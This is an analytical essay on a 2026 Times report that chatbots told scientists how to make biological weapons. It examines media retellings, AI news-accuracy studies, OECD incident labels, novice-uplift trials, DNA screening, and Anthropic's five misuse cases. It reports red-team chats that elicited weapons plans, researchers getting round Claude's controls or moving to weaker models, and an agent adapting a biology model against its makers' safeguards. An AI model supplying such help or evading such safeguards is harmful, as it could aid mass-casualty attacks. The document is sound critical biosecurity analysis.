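A failed search is stronger evidence that an article doesn't exist when the search was more likely to find it. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rumoured article exists. If a search would find an existing article 95 times in 100, a failed search lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. If it would find the article only 10 times in 100, which is plausible within hours of publication, the chance falls only to 47 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an empty result that would be strong evidence against an old story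 is almost no evidence against a new one.

Other evidence appeared the same day, when SFist published its summary. The MIT Media Lab later posted on its website the part of Dance's article about the conversations Esvelt had shared, which it would hardly have done if he had shared none. The companies' replies are even more persuasive, because all three had a reason to say that the transcripts were fake, and the Times reported no such claim from any of them.

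A narrower complaint would have been reasonable, since the public can't read the full transcripts and has to trust the people who did. AI Directory's article handled the background well. It explained that much of the information is already online and that using it takes equipment, materials and laboratory skill. It compared this to following a complicated recipe, where the cooking is the hard part. It also advised readers to look for clear sourcing "when alarming claims spread".

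The error could spread, because AI assistants retrieve web pages to answer questions. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC reporter Germain explains how a single page can shape what ChatGPT or Gemini tells people. He recalls that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on. An assistant asked whether scientists really gave the Times transcripts might well retrieve AI Directory's denial first, because that article answers almost exactly this question and, unlike the Times's, is free to read.

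### How often assistants get the news wrong

AI Directory's denial is a single case, but a large study by the EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published on 21 October 2025, gives some idea of how common such failures were. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about news and current affairs to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The broadcasters' journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers in June and July of that year.

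| Finding | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one problem of any severity | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| A major accuracy error | 20% |
| Gemini: at least one significant issue | 76% |
| Gemini: a significant sourcing issue | 72% |
| Each of the other three: a significant sourcing issue | below 25% |

The EBU and BBC found that sourcing was the biggest cause of significant issues, and were especially worried about answers that attribute a false claim to a named news organisation. Such answers misinform the user and damage the outlet, which may never have published the claim.

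The figure of 45 per cent includes answers with significant sourcing issues, such as giving no usable source, even if their facts are correct. The headline of an article on journalism.co.uk, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, presents the figure as a count of errors. The article's text gives a better number for factual mistakes, 20 per cent, which includes invented details and outdated information.

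Gemini accounts for much of the overall result. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 35 per cent for significant issues and about 17 per cent for sourcing. With some 750 answers each, the gap between Gemini and the others is too large to be due to chance. All four assistants had the problem, but Gemini users were far more likely to encounter it, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion in an EBU press release (2025) that the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant".

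The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers and the EBU and its members were pressing European and national regulators to enforce laws on the integrity of information. That is a reason to check how strictly they defined "significant", but it would not explain why the same journalists marked Gemini so much lower than its rivals.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares the EBU study with an earlier one that the BBC published in February 2025. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in the earlier study to 37 per cent in the later one. The 37 per cent figure can't cover the whole EBU study, where the share was 45 per cent, so it presumably covers only the BBC's part.

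The EBU wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis. The 2025 results describe assistants from almost a year before the Times report, and Google has released newer models since, so they are a poor guide to how often Gemini would get the April story wrong today. The kinds of mistake are still useful to know. The toolkit's list includes an "over-confident tone" and an "inaccurate claim about source availability", which describes AI Directory's denial well.

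The study tested answers to readers' questions, while AI Directory and PulseAugur published text that no reader had requested. A user who doubts an assistant's answer can ask another question, but a reader of AI Directory's article may not suspect that a model wrote it.

### An "incident" in the OECD's database

The OECD's incident monitor, which collects and categorizes news about harm from AI, filed the Times story under the title *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* and classed it as an "AI incident" rather than an "AI hazard". The OECD labels both the summary and the reasoning as AI-generated and asks people not to report them as its own official views or those of its member countries. The classification is therefore not an OECD ruling.

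The organisation has set out what the two terms mean. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger. In the wording that the research blog beSpacific quotes, an incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

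- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event in which the same causes "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The difference is whether the harm has happened. The OECD paper has further categories for severity, including serious incidents, serious hazards and disasters.

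The monitor's reasoning is that the chatbots' "actionable, detailed plans" for weapons are directly related to harm to health and communities. A plan to hurt people is related to harm, but the definition requires that the AI system led to harm.

The scientists had only read transcripts, and no harm had occurred. But according to the monitor's text, the chatbots' outputs "have been tested and shared with experts", which confirmed the role of AI "in enabling this harm".

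The monitor's reasoning relies mainly on the arrest in Gujarat, because that is the only part of the story with an alleged attacker. According to the monitor, a man's arrest for planning an attack after consulting AI indicates "realized harm or at least direct facilitation of harm". But the Times report mentions no victims. Even if the chatbot's answers helped the doctor, helping with an attack that the police prevented would not meet the definition, which requires that an injury or another listed harm follow.

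The last step of the reasoning is that people used AI in ways that "have led or could lead to significant harm". "Have led" describes an incident, and "could lead" describes a hazard. An event needs to meet only one of these conditions, so this test confuses the two by counting every hazard as an incident.

The same entry lists "Physical (death)" among the harm types. The only deaths in the Times report are the five from the 2001 anthrax letters, long before chatbots.

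The word "indirectly" in the definition is broad enough that someone could argue the transcripts harmed communities by frightening people or by showing would-be attackers that chatbots would help. But that reading would make any alarming news about AI an incident, and the OECD would have had little reason to define hazards separately.

Red-team results therefore fit the definition of a hazard much better. Relman was testing a product still in development, and Esvelt was looking for weaknesses. Neither meant to hurt anyone, but their findings matter because someone else might get similar answers and use them. The scientists and the companies disagree about whether that "could plausibly" happen. On the scientists' view, the chats are a hazard, perhaps a serious one. They might not be a hazard at all if the companies are entirely right that the chats were too vague to enable harm.

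The monitor classified the July news about ChatGPT's users the same way, partly for a different reason. According to the OECD entry, the answers were accessible enough for users "to potentially carry out these harmful acts", which again describes a hazard. The entry also cites a violation of international laws on weapons of mass destruction. The OECD's list includes breaches of laws that protect rights, but not violations of weapons laws, which the model seems to have substituted to suit the story. The July case is still the better candidate of the two, since real users had asked the questions and OpenAI had blocked some of them, but the entry identifies nobody who came to harm.

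Other definitions would give different results. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

The working definition in that 2025 paper covers events that caused real harm and "near misses", which could have caused harm but did not. The alleged plot in Gujarat might count as a near miss if the chatbot's answers brought the doctor any closer to an attack. Relman's test would be an odd fit even as a near miss, because a test can reveal something about a danger without anyone narrowly escaping harm.

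The label matters because people use incident records for different purposes. The paper's examples include spotting new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance policies. Someone looking for new risks would want the Times story recorded and would lose nothing if the monitor called it a hazard. An insurer estimating how often AI injures or kills people would be misled by the present entry, and by the July one, which also lists death among its harms.

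## What biosecurity specialists said and what the studies support

Biosecurity specialists wrote less about the Times report than the general news sites did. Most who mentioned it gave it a line or a paragraph in a newsletter, and they were generally glad that a large newspaper had covered their subject.

### The newsletters and a GNET essay

*This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* (2026), a weekly digest from the University of Virginia, listed the article first and predicted that it "will (and should) make the rounds". The writer didn't say why people should read it, but the summary suggests some reasons by highlighting the detail of the plans, the departure of White House biosecurity staff, and the older models with weaker guardrails that stay available after companies fix newer ones. Few general outlets had noticed the point about older models.

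The digest left out the companies' replies, the low odds of a catastrophe and the research on novices. It also said ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were "sometimes volunteering strategic details" that nobody had requested. In the Times report, only Relman described unrequested answers, and he was talking about an unnamed chatbot. Expertise in the field did not prevent this mistake, and Mugglehead made a similar one a day later.

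*Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biodefence and AI, was less enthusiastic. "I don't love the article," its writer said on 3 May, while welcoming coverage by one of the country's biggest newspapers. The writer didn't explain why, but the next item may suggest a reason. The writer has long thought that the biggest risk comes from a capable person using an AI agent to adapt specialised biology software, not from a complete beginner with a chatbot. Dance wrote mostly about chatbots and discussed the specialised models only in his last paragraphs.

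As evidence, the newsletter described a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. One of the study's authors, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent over a weekend to adapt a biological model in a way that its makers had tried to prevent. The institute called this a "small case study", but the newsletter's heading begins "Confirmed", which is too strong a word for a result from one person's weekend of work.

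Pandora Report (2026), another biodefence newsletter, listed the Times article without comment. The same group of links includes an essay by Abi Olvera on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a task and cannot easily write down. The need for this knowledge is the main objection to the article's headline, though the editor may not have meant the two pieces to be read together.

The longest specialist response came in August from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, used the Times report to argue that chatbots may lower the barriers to attacks with toxins. Intelligence services have traditionally watched for visible signs, such as unusual purchases, suspicious laboratory work and the movements of trained people. A plotter who does the early research in a private conversation with a chatbot leaves fewer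 of these signs. This point about detection is good even if the chatbot teaches the plotter nothing new. But a plotter who read scientific papers was also hard to detect, so the change may be smaller than the essay implies.

There is less evidence that the barriers themselves are falling. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally made a crude and very impure product. She also cites a private firm's assessment of the Gujarat case, which involved the only alleged attacker in the Times story. According to that assessment, the doctor had used search engines and at least one chatbot to research chemicals and suppliers, but had not managed to isolate the toxin when the police stopped him. The Times had reported that he sought advice, but not how far he got.

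Alexe calls the virus in the 8,000-word answer "pandemic-era", a phrase that Ynetnews used and the Times did not. She also writes that the companies denied the chats would help an "untrained person", but OpenAI's statement did not include that limit. So by August, wording from the retellings, or changes like theirs, had appeared in the specialist literature.

### Complaints about hype and publicity

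Searches found no specialist who published a detailed argument that the Times report was exaggerated. The available criticism addresses warnings about AI and biological weapons in general, and some of it predates the article.

An undated newsletter essay, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, makes the case most bluntly. It uses arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg's list of what a biological attacker must do: obtain the right strain, handle it, grow it, store and scale it up, and disperse it. The essay accepts that an unrestricted AI model could help with the middle steps, but says that obtaining the strain and dispersing it are big obstacles that alarming articles always leave out.

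The complaint doesn't fit the Times report, in which experts supplied chats about both laboratory work and logistics. Jens Kuhn agreed with the essay that turning a virus into a weapon is a major difficulty, but he concluded that the chats about logistics could help skilled people with it. If dispersal is one of the hard parts, those chats deserve more attention than the ones about laboratory work. The essay's scepticism is easier to defend when applied to the quality of the advice in those chats.

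The essay also questions who would want such a weapon, since a lone killer can buy a rifle, and challenges readers to name a terrorist group that wants one. The Gujarat prosecution is a partial example because investigators link the accused to Islamic State, but his alleged weapon was a toxin that cannot spread from person to person.

This essay also cites Cassidy Nelson, who told the Times that the safeguards were flimsy. It quotes an article in which she and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states, organised groups and simpler weapons. That complaint is compatible with what Nelson told the Times, because a company can focus too much on one threat and still guard against it poorly.

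An older essay from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which the Argentine defence university UNDEF reposted as *El desinterés y la exageración confunden los riesgos reales*, objects to headlines in particular. It begins with three of them, including one from a Times opinion piece, and says that managing the risks "is rarely aided by hype". Its account of the technology is out of date because it relies on a 2023 assessment that compared AI to an extremely junior analyst. Its historical argument has aged better. Living organisms change and react to handling, so turning them into weapons takes a long process of trial and error, which the essay considers a greater barrier than obtaining the material.

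Esvelt had already raised and answered the fear that articles like Dance's could guide bad actors. Researchers who publish in this field face the same charge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) concede that their paper creates an "attention hazard", meaning that it shows people where to look. They defend publication by arguing that hiding the evidence would hold back better safeguards, and say they left out all operational detail. The same defence works for the Times where it withheld specifics, but less well for outlets that repeated the specifics it did print, because they added publicity and no evidence.

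### What a transcript can settle

Headlines about the story blurred three questions: whether a chatbot will answer a dangerous request, whether its answer is correct, and whether the answer helps somebody succeed. Read literally, "A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons" means only that the chatbots answered, though most readers will also take it to mean that the answers were right. The word "actionable" in Futurism's headline can also be read to mean that the answers would help somebody succeed.

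The chats show that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each gave an expert something he thought they should have refused. But a dozen or so selected conversations can't show how often chatbots refuse. To measure that, researchers put a fixed set of questions to many models and count the refusals, as in *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological requests.

Experts can only partly judge whether a transcript is accurate by reading it. A virologist can spot a wrong step, as the scientist in the Midwest did, but some errors would appear only when somebody tried the procedure. When Moritz Hanke called some of the strategies realistic, he was judging a plan, not the accuracy of each sentence.

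A transcript cannot show that an answer helped someone succeed, because it ends before the practical work would begin. Most of the companies' replies nevertheless addressed whether the answers helped, while the headlines were about whether the chatbots should have given them. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that a chat did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm, even if ChatGPT should not have answered, as the Times said.

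### The virology test

Dance wrote that ChatGPT had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists and that the result "shocked the field". The figure comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in April 2025. Its questions are about practical problems with laboratory procedures, the sort a researcher might take to a more experienced colleague.

Zhang and colleagues, who later used the same test, write that each question comes with 4 to 10 statements and that an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. The chance of guessing correctly is between 1 in 16 and 1 in 1,024. The experts who set the human standard averaged 22 per cent. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

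The 94 per cent figure means that the model scored higher than 94 per cent of the experts, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model got 94 per cent of the questions right. Specialists average 22 per cent on the test, so a model can beat nearly all of them and still get many answers wrong.

The result is strong evidence that a chatbot can give correct advice on virology, and it covers questions in the experts' own specialities. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, so the test doesn't show whether a beginner could work out what had gone wrong and how to ask about it. Nobody carried out the advice. *BioTIER* describes the test as taking "one step toward the lab", which seems about right. The test doesn't cover whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests, nor does it cover money, equipment or the release of a weapon.

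### 153 novices in a laboratory

To measure uplift, the help that an AI system adds, researchers need to compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't. If a share *p*₁ of the first group and a share *p*₀ of the second succeed at a task, the uplift is the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. The group without a chatbot should still have the internet, because a real attacker would. This addresses the objection that the information is already online, because the two groups would do equally well if search engines were just as good. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that gaps in tests and data make it difficult to set credible baselines for such comparisons.

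Early studies did not test laboratory work. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that a RAND exercise had tested whether people could plan an attack, and an OpenAI experiment had tested whether they could find key information. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in creating a threat. Walsh thought even this might overstate the result, since nobody had created anything.

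In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. This is almost certainly the study "backed by AI companies" that Dance mentioned in his forty-second paragraph. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless stand-ins. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

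The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Five of the 76 participants with only the internet did so (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with chatbots (5.2 per cent). The chatbot group was more successful at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent) and did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

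One problem was that the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and novices could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, participants with chatbots came to think less of them, while those without became more confident that chatbots would have helped.

These results are reassuring, but less so than completion rates of 5.2 per cent for the chatbot group and 6.6 per cent for the internet group suggest. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group (some 14 people) and 40 per cent of the chatbot group (some 31) to finish, but only five and four did. With numbers that small, chance could mask almost any effect. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so if chatbots had raised completion from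 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would probably have missed it.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit looks more likely than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for these participants and models. But the researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

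The trial did not reproduce the conditions of an attack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But the participants had only eight weeks and fixed hours, and a determined person could take longer. The models ran with their safety classifiers off, so the trial didn't test refusals. It also ended in August 2025, and the companies have released far more capable models since.

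The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies that would prefer a reassuring answer, partly funded the trial. It and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The advance registration and blind assessment protect well against bias, and the researchers reported the signs of benefit. Two of the seven experts who reviewed the chats for the Times also had roles in the trial. Kuhn sat on the advisory board, and Hanke on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions. Dance mentioned neither role. Both would have been useful to know, because they mean that two of the people alarmed by the transcripts knew the best evidence on novices from working on the trial.

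### "Already on the internet"

In a study that also came out in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biological problems to solve on a computer, with or without chatbots. Both groups could search the web. The results seem at first to contradict the laboratory trial.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks | Written questions and coding |
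| Success without chatbots | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with chatbots | 5.2% | Over 17% |

The paper's abstract says that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review of the field, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds (right answers per wrong answer), and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. That is still a large effect, as is 2.63, the lower end of the range for the odds ratio.

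On three of the four tests that experts also took, novices with chatbots beat the experts, who had no AI and much less time. But novices who said they were completely certain of an answer were right less than half the time, even with chatbots.

This greatly weakens the argument that the chats can be dismissed because the information was "already on the internet". The participants without chatbots could use the same internet, and most of them could not find or assemble the answers. The Bulletin essay had partly conceded this when it said the information was open to anyone with "above average search capabilities", which many people don't have.

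The advantage disappeared on one set of problems, for which the researchers gave the human participants the key scientific paper at the start. Those without chatbots scored 58 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for those with them. This suggests that much of a chatbot's value lies in finding and selecting the right material, though an omission from the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models make the result harder to interpret.

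The abstract also says that 89.6 per cent of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The body of the paper says they gave "no indication of difficulty", which might mean only that they did not mention any. The figure still suggests weak safeguards, but it does not come from asking people directly.

The rival claim, that chatbots can now enable an attack, depends on the computer results carrying over into a laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence that for novices they mostly did not. Brent and McKelvey dispute that hands-on skill is such a barrier. Part of their evidence is the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb, apparently without the training such work is supposed to require. His success shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn a hard practical skill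 from written sources, but explosives, unlike many biological agents, do not have to be kept alive. Kuhn and Gustavo Palacios worried about people who already have the skills, and neither study tested such people. According to the September review, people with some university biology are likely to benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers, and specialists are likely to gain mainly speed and breadth.

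### Screening orders for DNA

The *Science* paper that Dance cited is about AI protein design tools rather than chatbots. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested the software that companies use to compare orders for synthetic DNA with known dangerous sequences. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who led the project, explained in Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* that the team wanted to know whether AI design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure, and perhaps its function, but the software no longer detected it. The tools could do this, and the software missed thousands of the rewritten versions.

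The team then worked with DNA companies on a fix. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an account of the project, reports that screening afterwards detected an average of 97 per cent of the versions that computer analysis had judged most worrying. Dance gave no figure for the fix, so Times readers would know about the gap in screening but not how much of it the team had closed.

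The label "most worrying" is based on a computer's prediction. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* cautions that researchers have confirmed the function of only some such proteins in the laboratory. A rewritten toxin that slipped past the software would harm nobody if it no longer worked. Dance wrote of variants of "dangerous agents", but a single protein is a long way from a working virus. The study measured one checkpoint that an attacker might have to pass. It involved no novices, and it does not show how many orders go unchecked because the seller does no screening.

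In June 2026 the heads of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a letter asking Congress to close that last gap by making screening compulsory for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, according to Fortune (2026), which mentioned the Times report as background. The proposal is sensible whatever one thinks of chatbots, since it would also stop a plotter who had learned everything from textbooks. It also suits the signatories, because the new legal duty would fall on another industry.

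### Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published an account of five cases in which scientists had used Claude, or tried to, for work that could have supported biological weapons. These people were not testers, and neither were the users in the July Wall Street Journal report, but they seem to have been trained researchers, unlike most of those users.

*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's newsletter article, summarises the five cases. A group linked to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude spent weeks trying to adapt bird flu to people. A third case was a funding application to alter relatives of smallpox. The other two involved toxins, one of them in a search for painkillers and antidepressants. The article's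 subtitle calls the cases "five concerning chats", which understates the weeks of work on bird flu.

Anthropic took the cases it found as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get round its controls to do work with both peaceful and military uses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes a passage from the report in which the company says the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

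Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that nobody could tell from the report whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. Someone who hid their identity from Anthropic might be doing secret military research, but might equally be a scientist who wanted the best available tool and lived in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases but thought it bad news that both steps had been voluntary.

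In one case Claude refused, and the group took its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. A refusal by one chatbot does little good if another complies, and comparisons of single models can miss this problem. The published accounts don't report how accurate Claude's help was in the other cases, or whether anyone produced anything with it.

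Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70 per cent said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That figure combines experts who see the danger today with those who only expect it. Their chief concern was that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled actors and states. The September cases point towards skilled ones, and a trial of Boston undergraduates provides very little evidence about them.
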